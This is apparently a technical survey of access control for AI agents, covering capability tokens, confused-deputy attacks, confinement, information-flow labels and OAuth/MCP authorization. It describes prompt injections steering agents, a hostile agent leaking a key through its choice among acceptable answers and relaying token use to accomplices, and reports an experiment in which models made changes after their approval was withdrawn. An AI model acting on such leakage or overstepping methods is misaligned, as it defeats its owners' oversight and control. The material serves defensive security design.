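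*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes chains like this for AI agents. In its example, a user planning a holiday signs a token that gives a coordinating agent, Atlas, a $5,000 budget. Atlas signs a narrower token that lets a flight agent reserve seats for up to $1,500. The airline checks the signatures and confirms that no link grants more than the one before it. When the user approves the plan, Atlas revokes the reservation tokens and issues payment tokens.

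Subramanian and Sengupta note that deciding whether one grant is narrower than another depends on what the rights mean. A macaroon doesn't require this comparison because the serving program applies every restriction in the chain, and a service could do the same with a signed chain.

Neither method is enough to enforce a total budget. If Atlas gave each of four agents a budget of $5,000, no link would exceed the one before it, but together the agents could spend $20,000. The airline and the hotel see different branches of the chain, so a payment service or some other common point has to track total spending.

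| | Macaroon | Signed chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can verify it | Only a program with the root key | Anyone with the first issuer's public key |
| What an attacker gains by breaking into a verifier | The power to create any token for that service | No power to create tokens |
| How a holder passes it on | Adds a caveat and computes one hash | Signs a statement that names the recipient's key |
| What a copied token is worth | Full use, unless a caveat requires a private key | Nothing, if the service demands proof of the recipient's key |

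Signed chains take more computing. Birgisson and colleagues measured 458 microseconds for signing with RSA, a common public-key method, and 54,000 microseconds for generating a new key pair. These delays hardly matter for an agent that spends seconds on each step. Madden (2024), in a presentation on macaroons, gave the lack of a standard as a more practical reason to avoid them.

### What a misled holder can do

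Hardy's solution works because the attacker has to choose which file the compiler writes to. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities cannot prevent all attacks of this kind. They studied a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside trusted code. They define a program as free of confused deputies if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot affect the final value or could have written it directly.

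Capabilities stop an attacker from handing trusted code a reference to a protected location. But if the trusted code already holds that reference, the attacker may be able to influence what it writes there. For example, a web server may hold a legitimate capability for a database and write visitors' input to it. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities are sufficient if trusted code never holds a reference to anything the attacker wants to change, but acknowledged that this condition excludes almost all useful programs.

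A prompt injection exploits the same weakness. If instructions in a document cause the testing agent to use its remaining calls on an attacker's questions, every call still satisfies the token's caveats.

The harness can also bring back Hardy's original problem. In *Confused deputy*, a 2026 discussion on a mailing list for capability designers, one participant observed that a deputy can keep its capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. A harness does this when it holds tokens for many tools and uses whichever one the model's output names. In the same discussion, the programmer Douglas Crockford stated the principle "You can always compromise your own security" and imagined a villain who asks a deputy for its private key and gets it.

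Rajani and colleagues proposed a system that labels each value with the least trusted source that influenced it, and blocks writes of that value to a protected location if the source is not trusted enough. The full version, which also tracks influence on the program's decisions, prevents every confused deputy attack in their programming language. It is hard to apply to a language model, because any part of the text that the model reads may influence its output. If the system assumed that all of the text did, it would have to block all of an agent's protected writes after the agent had read one untrusted web page.

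### What a hostile holder can do

If the agent itself works against its owner, it still cannot widen the macaroon it has or forge a new one, since a guess at a 128-bit signature has about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of success. But it can use all 500 calls for any purpose, because the token limits only the model, the operation, the time and the number of calls, and the serving program cannot observe the agent's reasons.

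The agent can also pass the token to another program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro argued that capability systems can stop rights from spreading, contrary to a common claim. If Alice, Bob and Carol are three programs, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has a reference to Bob. An owner who does not trust Bob can therefore withhold that reference from Alice.

Miller and colleagues were responding partly to an attack that Earl Boebert described in 1984 on a system meant to let information flow from low-security programs to high-security ones, but not back. A low-security program has a capability for writing to a low-security memory area and stores it there. A high-security program, which may read the area, picks up the capability and uses it to write secrets there. They replied that most capability systems store capabilities separately from ordinary data, so permission to read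 data does not include permission to collect capabilities.

This reply does not help with macaroons or signed tokens, because they are ordinary data, and an agent that can send text can send its token. Miller and colleagues classed an early form of signed certificate as a "key" that its holder can copy for anyone, and accepted that rights can spread without restriction when capabilities work like keys.

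In a comment that Frantz (2015) replied to on a cryptography mailing list, Jerry Leichter complained that *Capability Myths Demolished* "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the basic model. The complaint is fair if someone uses the paper's conclusions to defend tokens sent over the internet, but it is weaker for the operating systems that Miller and colleagues discussed, several of which had already separated capabilities from data.

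A copy of a sender-constrained token is useless without the agent's private key, but the agent can still use its own token on behalf of an accomplice. The accomplice sends questions to the agent, which forwards them to the model and returns the answers. The serving program receives correctly signed requests from the right agent. If the token allows 500 calls in 30 minutes, the accomplice can get an answer every 3.6 seconds on average.

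Miller and Shapiro explain this by distinguishing permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly, and authority also includes effects it can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies of it, Bob has authority to read the file even though he lacks permission. Neither a token format nor an access list can prevent this while Alice and Bob can communicate, because Alice only does what her permission allows.

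The remaining option is to stop them from communicating. Miller and Shapiro describe a customer, Cassie, who wants to use a calculator program from Max without letting it send her data back to him. If Max gives her the code, she can start the program herself and supply all its references, so it has no connection to Max. If he offers a calculator that is already running, she cannot tell what else it is connected to. Similarly, the owner of an agent can run a third-party tool in isolation with only the tokens it needs, but cannot isolate an outside service this way. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of permitted actions.

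Narrow tokens are still useful when the owner cannot cut off communication, because the accomplice gets no more than the agent has. In the model test, the accomplice can get at most 500 answers from M7 and no access to the weights.

### Taking a right back

Access given through a capability can be revoked, using a method Redell described in 1974. Critics have also claimed that nobody can revoke a capability, which is literally true in an object-capability system, since only the holder can delete a reference. In Redell's method, Alice gives Bob a reference to a small forwarding program that passes his messages on to Carol, instead of a reference to Carol herself. Alice keeps a switch that stops the program. When she uses it, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he has shared his reference with.

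Forwarding makes it harder to find out who has access. In 1984 Paul Karger and Andrew Herbert proposed giving security officers a list of everyone who could reach a compromised object. Miller and Shapiro pointed out that the list would leave out Bob if Alice followed good security practice and gave him access through a forwarding program, because his access would then depend on what that program does.

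A service that accepts macaroons can revoke one by deleting its root key, if it stores a separate key for each token. It can also keep a list of revoked tokens, or make tokens expire very quickly. With the third-party caveat described above, the approval service can stop issuing confirmations, and the token becomes useless within a minute.

Each revocation method except a short lifetime requires the service to look something up or the holder to fetch something new. A service that checks tokens without contacting anyone cannot learn that the owner has revoked one. If the owner revoked a 30-minute token after five minutes, it would still work for another 25, long enough for a hostile agent to spend the whole allowance. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay of an online check acceptable in most cases because network access is widely available. In their example, the user can stop everything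 by revoking Atlas's token, since each service that follows the chain back will find that the first grant is no longer valid.

### Between the approval and the effect

Even an online check can come too early. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers an agent that reads an approval, prepares to release some software, and sends the request later. If the owner withdraws the approval in the meantime, a service that checks only the software's version will still carry out the release and report success, because the software has not changed.

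Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that vendors have since fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five of them, an approval remained in force after something relevant had changed. For example, OpenClaw would run an approved script after somebody had rewritten it. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the product did. One version of Cursor, for example, displayed a command for approval but hid some of its arguments.

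His remedy, commit-time authorisation, requires the service to check authority as part of the operation that makes the change, so that nothing can intervene. At that moment, at least one justification must meet all of these conditions:

- The approval is still in force and names this exact action.
- The facts on which the approval depended are still true.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
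- The request matches the approved action, target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the task or the branch of work it belongs to.

The conditions must all hold for the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket advances to version 8, and a second manager approves the change for that version but then withdraws the approval. A service that checks separately for an approval still in force and an approval with the current version number would find both and make the change, although no valid approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring each piece of evidence to identify the justification it belongs to.

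A computer-checked proof shows that a service following these rules never makes a change without a valid justification. The proof assumes that every change goes through the check, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that the services supplying the evidence are honest. It covers a mathematical model of the system, so the actual software could still contain mistakes.

If separate services manage the approval and the resource, a single operation cannot check both. The approval service instead issues a reservation, which permits one exact change, once, before it expires. Until then, the resource service may make the change even if the owner has withdrawn the approval. If the reservation lasts 30 seconds and each service's clock is within 0.1 seconds of the true time, the change may happen up to 30.2 seconds after the approval service issues the reservation.

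Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice that they had lost authority without such a check. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions held, and during each task the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often it completed the task with an unauthorised change.

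| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some requests. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in only 12, which explains most of the difference between them. The results with no signal are partly unavoidable, because the agents' ordinary tools could reveal only 14 of the 36 changes. Even in those 14 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol made 8 unauthorised changes and Sonnet made 9.

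In a second experiment, agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. When the service checked only the version, GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable published to the production system in all 12 runs in which the owner had silently withdrawn permission. When the service also checked the permission, they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test area instead, as their instructions allowed. A well-behaved agent that receives good notices may rarely need the check, but a hostile agent could ignore every notice. In a separate measurement, the checking software added an average of less than a millisecond to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

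### Identity, capabilities or both

The strongest argument for access by identity is that an administrator can manage it in one place. They can read the list for a resource, recognise the names on it and remove one without tracking down copies of a token, and the change can apply to the next request. The log also shows which program made each request. An investigator can start from the list and the log, although neither identifies accomplices.

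The case for capabilities is strongest when agents create other agents. Miller and colleagues observed that access lists usually name user accounts, because administrators cannot keep up with programs that constantly start and stop. If the testing agent starts 40 helpers, either somebody has to add 40 names to the right lists or the helpers must share one identity and its permissions. With macaroons, the agent can compute 40 hashes and give each helper a different set of restrictions. Capabilities also avoid Hardy's confused deputy problem, which remains even with more detailed access lists.

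The two approaches can work together. Subramanian and Sengupta tie each token to the key of the agent that receives it, so the service receives both the agent's identity and its permissions. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007) adds identity to an object-capability system without changing the application. It places intermediaries between programs that do not trust each other and logs who is responsible for serving each request, so the owners can attribute misbehaviour and suspend access.

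Hardy warned that some systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. This is a danger if a program's identity still grants permissions by itself, because an attacker can then name a resource that the program is allowed to reach without a token. The service avoids this danger if it always requires a token and uses identity only as a further restriction. The main drawback is that an agent must know a helper's public key before delegating anything to it.

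Subramanian and Sengupta's design also keeps the keys and tokens in a "wallet", a separate program that signs requests without revealing these credentials to the model. The wallet gives the same message for every refusal so that an attacker cannot learn its rules by trial and error. If the model is misled, the wallet will still sign any request that the token and the wallet's rules allow, so the owner should issue only tokens whose full use they could tolerate.

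## Why permission to read is hard to separate from power to leak

The serving program in the model test has to read the weights. Access control can keep other programs away from them, but it does not govern what the serving program does with the weights afterward. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on confidential data so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except its caller.

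In his setting, a customer gives private data to a service that somebody else owns and the customer does not trust, such as a program that calculates taxes. If the service gets the tax wrong, the customer has the result as evidence, but will usually see no sign if the service secretly sends the data to its owner.

### Storage, legitimate and covert channels

Lampson worked through several possible leaks and divided the channels they use into three kinds:

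| Channel | What it is | Example | Lampson's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Something the operating system maintains that the service can change and an outside program can observe | The service writes the data to a temporary file and gives its owner access | The operating system controls or copies shared items |
| Legitimate | An output that the service has to produce | The amount on the bill depends on the private data | The customer determines the bill from published prices |
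| Covert | An effect that nobody intended for communication | The service slows the machine down, and another program notices | The operating system makes the service's effect on the machine match what the customer specified |

Storage channels can be hard to recognise. Suppose the operating system stops anyone from writing to a file while another program is reading it. A service that may only read the file can then leak information to the service's owner by controlling when the owner can write to it. Lampson's solution was to let the service read a private copy. Many later writers use "covert channel" more broadly, to include hidden storage channels like this one.

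A program that keeps no data between calls and never calls another program cannot leak. Lampson considered these restrictions impractical, because even ordinary input and output involve the operating system. He therefore let a confined program call any program that the customer trusts, and any other program that is confined too. The operating system must be trusted, so it must block every channel. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify all the channels in even a moderately complex system. If blocking them takes too many resources, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the amount. For example, a strict format for bills could reduce what they reveal to "a few bits or tens of bits".

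*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) applies Lampson's confinement problem to AI agents that learn and act strategically. Once an agent is allowed to read confidential data, rules about which files and tools it can use do not determine whether the data can leak.

### Whether a right can spread

Permissions can spread, just as data can. Programs create files, start other programs and pass on rights, so the permission matrix keeps changing. Before granting a right, an owner would like to know whether later changes could give that right to a program that should never have it.

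Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question in a general model in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). A system has a matrix and a fixed list of commands. Each command can check that certain rights are present, and then add or remove rights, or create or destroy programs and files. For example, a command might give B the right to read a file if A owns it. A matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that lacked it. To make the question useful, the owner first removes from the matrix any programs that could grant the right but are trusted not to.

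Harrison and colleagues proved that this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every list of commands and every starting matrix. Their proof uses Turing machines, simple mathematical models of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. No algorithm can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The proof builds a permission system that imitates any given machine:

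- Each cell of the tape becomes a program, and a right that the program holds over itself represents the symbol in the cell.
- Each program owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The program at the machine's current position holds another right, which represents the machine's current state.
- Each move of the machine becomes a command that checks for the current state and symbol and replaces them. If the machine needs more tape, the command creates another program.

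The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could always decide safety could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

Harrison and colleagues wrote that this result should not "dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because a proof can still show that a particular system is safe. Real computers also have limited memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. But even if no command can create anything, answering it probably takes exponential time in the worst case. The question is also decidable when each command performs only one operation, but such a command cannot both create a file and record its owner. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the analysis of how hard this restricted case is, in *The Foundational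 work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. Researchers still study the question for newer models of access control, as in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025).

*SoK* (2025) similarly proves that no algorithm can determine, for every AI agent, whether it will ever exceed a fixed set of permissions. The proof describes an agent that simulates a Turing machine and attempts a forbidden deletion only if the machine halts. No test can therefore vet every agent perfectly in advance, but a reference monitor can still refuse the deletion when the agent attempts it. The problem that Harrison and colleagues identified is harder for a monitor to prevent, because every command that helps to spread the right may be one that the policy allows.

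### Rules simple enough to check

In *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, Lipton and Snyder (1977) made the question manageable by restricting how rights can change. Their take-grant model represents a system as a graph, with an arrow from each program to everything it has rights over. The "take" right lets a program copy any right its target holds, and the "grant" right lets it give its target any right the program holds. A program can also create new items and give up rights.

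Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, restated the main results. In a graph that contains only programs, one program can obtain a right that another holds if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows connects them. The direction of the arrows does not matter if everyone cooperates. Suppose the serving program can read the weights and has a take right over a logging program, which has no rights over the serving program. The logging program can still obtain the right to read the weights:

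1. The logging program creates a mailbox, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The serving program takes the grant right over the mailbox from the logging program.
3. The serving program grants the mailbox the right to read the weights.
4. The logging program takes that right from the mailbox.

The condition is more complicated if the graph also contains passive items such as files, but an algorithm can still check it in time proportional to the size of the graph. With 10,000 items and 50,000 arrows, the algorithm processes about 60,000 elements instead of trying every possible sequence of changes.

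Snyder also asked when a program can steal a right, meaning obtain it without any original holder granting it. To do so, the program must be able to acquire a take right over one of the holders. If nobody has a take right over the serving program, and no other program can read the weights, the logging program cannot steal access to them. Snyder's method also gives the smallest number of programs that must cooperate for a right to spread.

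An owner who wants guarantees about which rights agents can pass to each other should choose permission rules that allow this to be checked quickly, even if those rules exclude some useful policies. Macaroons are simpler still, because adding a caveat to a token can never widen the access it grants. But these guarantees cover only the spread of rights, so a program with permission to read a model's weights can still pass on a copy.

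### Labels that follow the data

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) separated the right to read information from the right to disseminate it. In her model, every piece of data has a label, and the policy states which labels information may flow between. The simplest version has two labels, secret and public, and lets information flow from public to secret but not the reverse. Any result calculated from both secret and public data is secret.

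Copying a secret value into a public file is an explicit flow. Denning also identified implicit flows, in which a secret affects whether something happens. Suppose a public flag starts at 1, and a program sets it to 0 if a secret score is below 50. The program never copies the score, but anyone who reads the flag afterwards learns whether the score was below 50, even if the program left the flag at 1.

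A system can enforce the labels by preventing any program that can read secret data from writing to public places. This blocks both kinds of flow, but it stops the serving program from publishing even a harmless message such as "server busy". A more precise method analyses the program's code before it runs. *Certification of programs for secure information flow* describes how a compiler can prove that supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input.

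If a monitor records every operation it blocks, a program can reveal a secret number by causing that many violations. Denning noted that certifying a program in advance also eliminates this leak, because a certified program cannot cause violations.

A compiler cannot certify a language model in this way, so label-based systems for agents, such as Fides (discussed in *Agent libOS*, 2026), apply their rules in the software around the model.

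### Testing for interference

Labels are a method of enforcement. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a property that such methods can aim for, called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. In the two-label case, for every sequence of commands *w* and every public user *u*:

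view(*u*, *w*) = view(*u*, *w* without the secret users' commands)

Suppose a disk has 100 free blocks. A secret user stores a one-block file, and a public user then asks how much space is left. The answer is 99. If we delete the secret user's command, the answer becomes 100, so the system fails the test even though the public user cannot open the file. Giving each group its own fixed share of the disk would fix this.

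According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference has been quite successful as a foundation for military systems that hold data at several security levels. But a proof of noninterference covers only the outputs included in the mathematical description of the system. If the description omits how long each answer takes, the proof does not rule out leaks through timing. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded cases in which users deduce secret facts from information they are allowed to see.

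### Why useful programs need exceptions

Strict noninterference between the weights and the testing agent would make the model test pointless, because the scores can measure the model only if changing the weights can change the answers. The policy has to let some information flow from the weights to the agent, but only through the query interface. Goguen and Meseguer's framework can express this kind of restriction.

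Deliberately releasing secret information is called declassification. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, give the example of a password check, which reveals information even when it rejects a guess, because the attacker learns that the guess is wrong. They classify release policies by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

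A policy that limits only what each release reveals can fail, because an attacker may combine several releases. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a shop that may record up to four digits of a customer's card number for each purchase. If an attacker can choose which digits, four purchases are enough to reveal all 16. Similarly, two averages that might each be acceptable to publish can together reveal one person's salary. If ten employees earn an average of $50,000, and nine of them earn an average of $49,000, the tenth earns $59,000.

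One response is robust declassification, which requires that an attacker who can influence the system learn no more than one who can only watch it. A prompt injection can violate this requirement by changing which permitted facts an agent releases.

### How much a permitted answer can carry

Suppose an agent has read a 256-bit secret key and answers customers' questions in free text. A filter checks every answer, but it would accept 1,024 different answers to each question. The agent's choice among them can carry log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, whatever the answers appear to be about, so the agent needs 26 answers to leak the whole key.

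The same calculation works for other forms of output:

| Permitted output | Possible answers | Bits per answer | Answers needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 | 39 |
| Free text with 1,024 acceptable answers | 1,024 | 10 | 26 |
| Free text with 1,048,576 acceptable answers | 1,048,576 | 20 | 13 |

A stricter filter slows the leak only slightly. If it rejects half of the 1,024 answers, the remaining 512 still carry 9 bits each, and the agent needs 29 answers instead of 26. Restricting answers to yes or no slows the leak much more but makes the agent less useful. Lampson's remedy for bills relies on the customer being able to calculate the bill from published prices. It does not work here because people usually ask an agent a question when they do not know the answer.

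An attacker may not need all 26 answers, because the first 20 could reveal 200 bits of the key and leave 2⁵⁶ possibilities. Modern computers can search that many if the attacker can check each guess quickly. A safe limit on output must therefore be well below the length of the key.

Average leakage can also be misleading. A program that reveals an entire 256-bit key in one run out of eight, and nothing in the others, leaks an average of only 32 bits per run. But an attacker who sees a single run has a one-in-eight chance of getting the whole key.

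Output limits are more effective for large secrets, since conveying 1 TB of weights at 10 bits per answer would take 800 billion answers.

### What still holds against a hostile program

A hostile agent doesn't need a covert channel if its ordinary answers can carry a secret. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* similarly points out that a malicious human user with a high clearance can compromise secret data without one.

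A limit on what the agent can read works regardless of the agent's goals. If the monitor blocks access to a randomly chosen key, and nothing the agent can see or receive from others depends on that key, the agent cannot reveal it. The guarantee is weaker for secrets that affect the agent's permitted inputs, such as the weights of a model it can query, because the agent may infer something about those secrets from the inputs.

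Limiting how much the agent sends can also work if the limit covers every route out. If an agent starts 40 helpers and each can send one 10-bit answer, together they can send 400 bits, more than enough for the key. The limit must also cover error messages, the timing of answers and anything else an accomplice can observe.

Neither limit controls what the permitted output means to an accomplice. A reviewer can confirm that an answer is accurate, relevant and polite, but the agent may have conveyed part of the key by choosing that answer over 1,023 equally good ones. If even a small leak would be unacceptable, the owner should keep the key away from the agent and let a separate program use it, as the wallet does in Subramanian and Sengupta's design.

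## How deployed standards identify agents and give them authority

Most companies control their agents with standards they already used for websites and cloud software. The main one is OAuth, which lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The user approves this at an authorisation server, which issues the program an access token. The service that holds the data then accepts the token. Many agents present such tokens over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way for agents to find and call tools.

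Suppose the scores from the model test are in a database, and a tool server called Scoreboard lets agents query it. A researcher asks the testing agent to compare last night's scores with last week's. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application. This example has five parties: the researcher, the agent's harness, the authorisation server, Scoreboard and the database.

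### An identity for the running program

If the harness has no identity of its own, it has to borrow the researcher's login, and the logs will attribute its actions to her. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, list SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) as one way to identify agents. SPIFFE gives cryptographic identities to running programs, so the harness could have a name such as `lab.example/testing-agent`. SPIRE, software that implements SPIFFE, issues the identity in four steps:

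1. A SPIRE helper program proves to a central server which machine it is running on.
2. The harness asks the helper for an identity, without presenting a password.
3. The helper asks the operating system or container platform about the harness, for example which user account it runs under and which software image it started from.
4. If the answers match an entry that an administrator has registered, the harness receives a private key and a certificate for its name. By default, the certificate is valid for an hour.

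The harness can use the certificate for mutual TLS, and the configuration file holds no permanent password for an attacker to steal. But all code in the process shares the identity, including any third-party skill the harness has loaded.

*Agentic JWT* (2025) proposes separate identities for agents that share a process. A small library checks the agent's code as it runs and issues tokens that record the intended step of the task. A prototype blocked impersonation, replayed messages and some routes for prompt injection, but it had not yet been fully evaluated. The library runs inside the requester, so a hostile harness could alter it.

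### From the user's approval to a token

The researcher now has to give the harness some of her authority. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the exchange goes as follows:

1. The harness calls Scoreboard without a token. Scoreboard refuses, and its reply tells the harness where to find the server's metadata and which permission it needs, here `scores:read`.
2. The harness reads the metadata, finds the authorisation server and identifies itself with a client ID. The preferred kind of client ID is a web address where the agent's developer publishes details of the program.
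3. The harness generates a random secret and opens the researcher's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains a hash of the secret, the permission and Scoreboard's address.
4. The researcher logs in and approves. The authorisation server sends a one-time code to the harness through her browser.
5. The harness sends the code and the secret to the authorisation server, which checks the secret against the hash and returns an access token. An attacker who intercepted only the code could not redeem it.
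6. The harness attaches the token to every request it sends to Scoreboard.

The researcher authenticates by logging in, and the two servers authenticate with their TLS certificates. The harness may not authenticate, because a harness on a user's own computer often has no secret that could prove which program it is. The authorisation server can then verify only that the program redeeming the code is the one that started the exchange. A harness on a company server could prove its identity with its SPIFFE certificate, but MCP does not yet have a standard way to do this.

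Scoreboard's address in step 3 follows RFC 8707, a standard for tying a token to one resource. Without this tie, if the researcher also used a calendar tool with a dishonest operator, the operator could take the token that the harness sends to the calendar and try it at Scoreboard. Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol similarly names the intended partner to stop a dishonest insider from using a message elsewhere.

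The harness must name Scoreboard even if the authorisation server does not support RFC 8707 and ignores the name. Protection therefore depends on Scoreboard, which must reject any token that was not issued specifically for it.

### The call to the database

Scoreboard now has a token that carries the researcher's authority, but MCP forbids forwarding it to the database. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the database might wrongly assume that Scoreboard had already validated the token, and might log the request as coming from the wrong program. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can also use the token at the others. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) similarly recommends a new token, with its own limits, for each hop.

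Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires that separate token but leaves open how Scoreboard gets it. One method is token exchange, which RFC 8693 defines. Scoreboard sends the first token to the authorisation server, proves its own identity and asks for a token for the database. If one authorisation server handles both services, the two tokens could contain the following:

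| Field | Token for Scoreboard | Token for the database |
|---|---|---|
| User | The researcher | The researcher |
| Current actor | The testing agent | Scoreboard |
| Earlier actor | None | The testing agent |
| Intended recipient | Scoreboard | The database |
| Permission | Read scores | Read two score tables |
| Lifetime | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Required key | The agent's | Scoreboard's |

Zitadel's *AI Agent Identity* explains that RFC 8693 allows both impersonation and delegation. With impersonation, the new token names only the researcher, so the database cannot distinguish Scoreboard from her. A delegation token has separate fields for the user and the program acting on her behalf.

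RFC 8693 requires the recipient to base its access decision on the current actor and to treat the record of earlier actors as information only. A conforming database can therefore log that the testing agent started the request, but cannot refuse the request on that basis. RFC 8693 also does not guarantee attenuation, because the authorisation server's policy determines whether the second token grants less than the first.

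Some databases do not accept OAuth tokens. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime with IBM Verify, HashiCorp Vault, MCP Server* describes a design for patient records in which a credential service issues a temporary database login seconds before a query runs. The login is for one operation on behalf of a particular clinician. The clinician's token is sent in the request headers, outside the text that the model reads.

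### Tokens that need a private key

Ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone with a copy can use them. If a thief finds the agent's token in a log ten minutes before it expires, and Scoreboard accepts ten calls per second, the thief can make 6,000 calls. Sender-constrained tokens prevent this because they are tied to a key that the requester must also use. OAuth has two standard ways to tie a token to a key.

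RFC 8705 uses mutual TLS. The token contains a hash of the harness's certificate, and Scoreboard checks that the connecting program used that certificate. A thief who has copied the token but not the private key cannot open a connection with that certificate.

RFC 9449, or DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), works over ordinary TLS. The token contains a fingerprint of the harness's public key. For each request, the harness signs a short proof containing the type of request, the server's address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. Scoreboard checks the signature and can reject a proof it has already received.

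A DPoP proof does not cover the content of the request. In MCP, agents send all tool calls to the same address with the same HTTP method, so a proof made for a request to read scores would also be valid for a request to delete them. A thief who has only the token cannot exploit this, but a compromised proxy that handles the decrypted traffic could hold back the original request and attach its proof to another one. The HTTP Message Signatures standard can prevent this by also signing a hash of the content.

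None of these methods helps if the attacker can get the harness to sign. Suppose a prompt injection causes the model to request the deletion of last night's scores, and the agent's token permits deletion. The harness signs the request with the right key. Scoreboard finds a valid token and a valid signature from the expected program, so it deletes the scores.

With DPoP, a thief who breaks into the harness could also make it sign proofs dated in the future, then use them with a copy of the token after the break-in ends. Scoreboard can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a recent random number that Scoreboard chose, as in challenge-response authentication.

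The Model Context Protocol (MCP) still uses bearer tokens. Its August 2026 roadmap includes finalising DPoP and encouraging its adoption. For now, the rules recommend short-lived tokens.

### What the MCP rules require

The current version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target date for the next version. MCP's authentication rules have changed often, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

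Authorisation is optional in MCP. Tool servers that support it over the web "should" follow the specification, which in standards is weaker than "must". The specification's guidance for local tool servers, which exchange messages directly with a program on the same machine, is to take credentials from their environment instead. A local server that does this relies on ambient authority.

Some of the strictest rules concern confused deputies. Suppose a tool server gives agents access to files at a storage company. The company knows the tool server by a single client ID, whichever agent is using it, but any program can register with the tool server. *Security Best Practices* describes how an attacker can exploit this:

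1. The researcher connects her own agent and approves the tool server at the storage company. The company stores a cookie in her browser to remember the approval.
2. The attacker registers a program with the tool server, gives a return address on the attacker's website, and sends the researcher a link that starts a new authorisation.
3. She clicks the link. The storage company recognises the cookie and skips its consent page.
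4. The tool server completes the authorisation and sends a one-time code to the attacker's return address.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the researcher's files through the tool server.

The storage company treats the request as coming from a tool server that the researcher has approved, and the tool server lets the attacker benefit from her approval. To prevent this, MCP requires the tool server to get the researcher's consent for each program before contacting the storage company. The consent page must show the program's name, the permissions and the return address. This protects the researcher from a program she has never approved, but not when a prompt injection misleads a program she has approved.

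Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new protection against an attacker who controls one of several authorisation servers that an agent uses. The attacker may try to make the agent send that server a code from an honest one. The harness must now record which authorisation server should answer and reject any answer that names a different one. However, servers do not yet have to include their names in their answers. If a server omits its name and has not advertised support for the check, the harness must proceed without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a future version.

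The harness finds the authorisation server by following addresses that the tool server supplies, so a malicious tool server could direct it to the internal address from which a cloud machine gets its credentials. The harness would then request the credentials, and error messages might reveal details of the reply to the attacker. MCP recommends that harnesses running on servers block private network addresses and check where redirects lead.

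The rules for adding permissions can weaken least privilege during a long task. The specification encourages a harness to start with few permissions and request more when a call fails. Each new request should also include the permissions the harness requested before, so that earlier calls keep working. If the testing agent reads scores, then adds a comment and finally changes a chart, it may end up with one token that permits all three. An attacker who misleads the agent at that point can use all three permissions.

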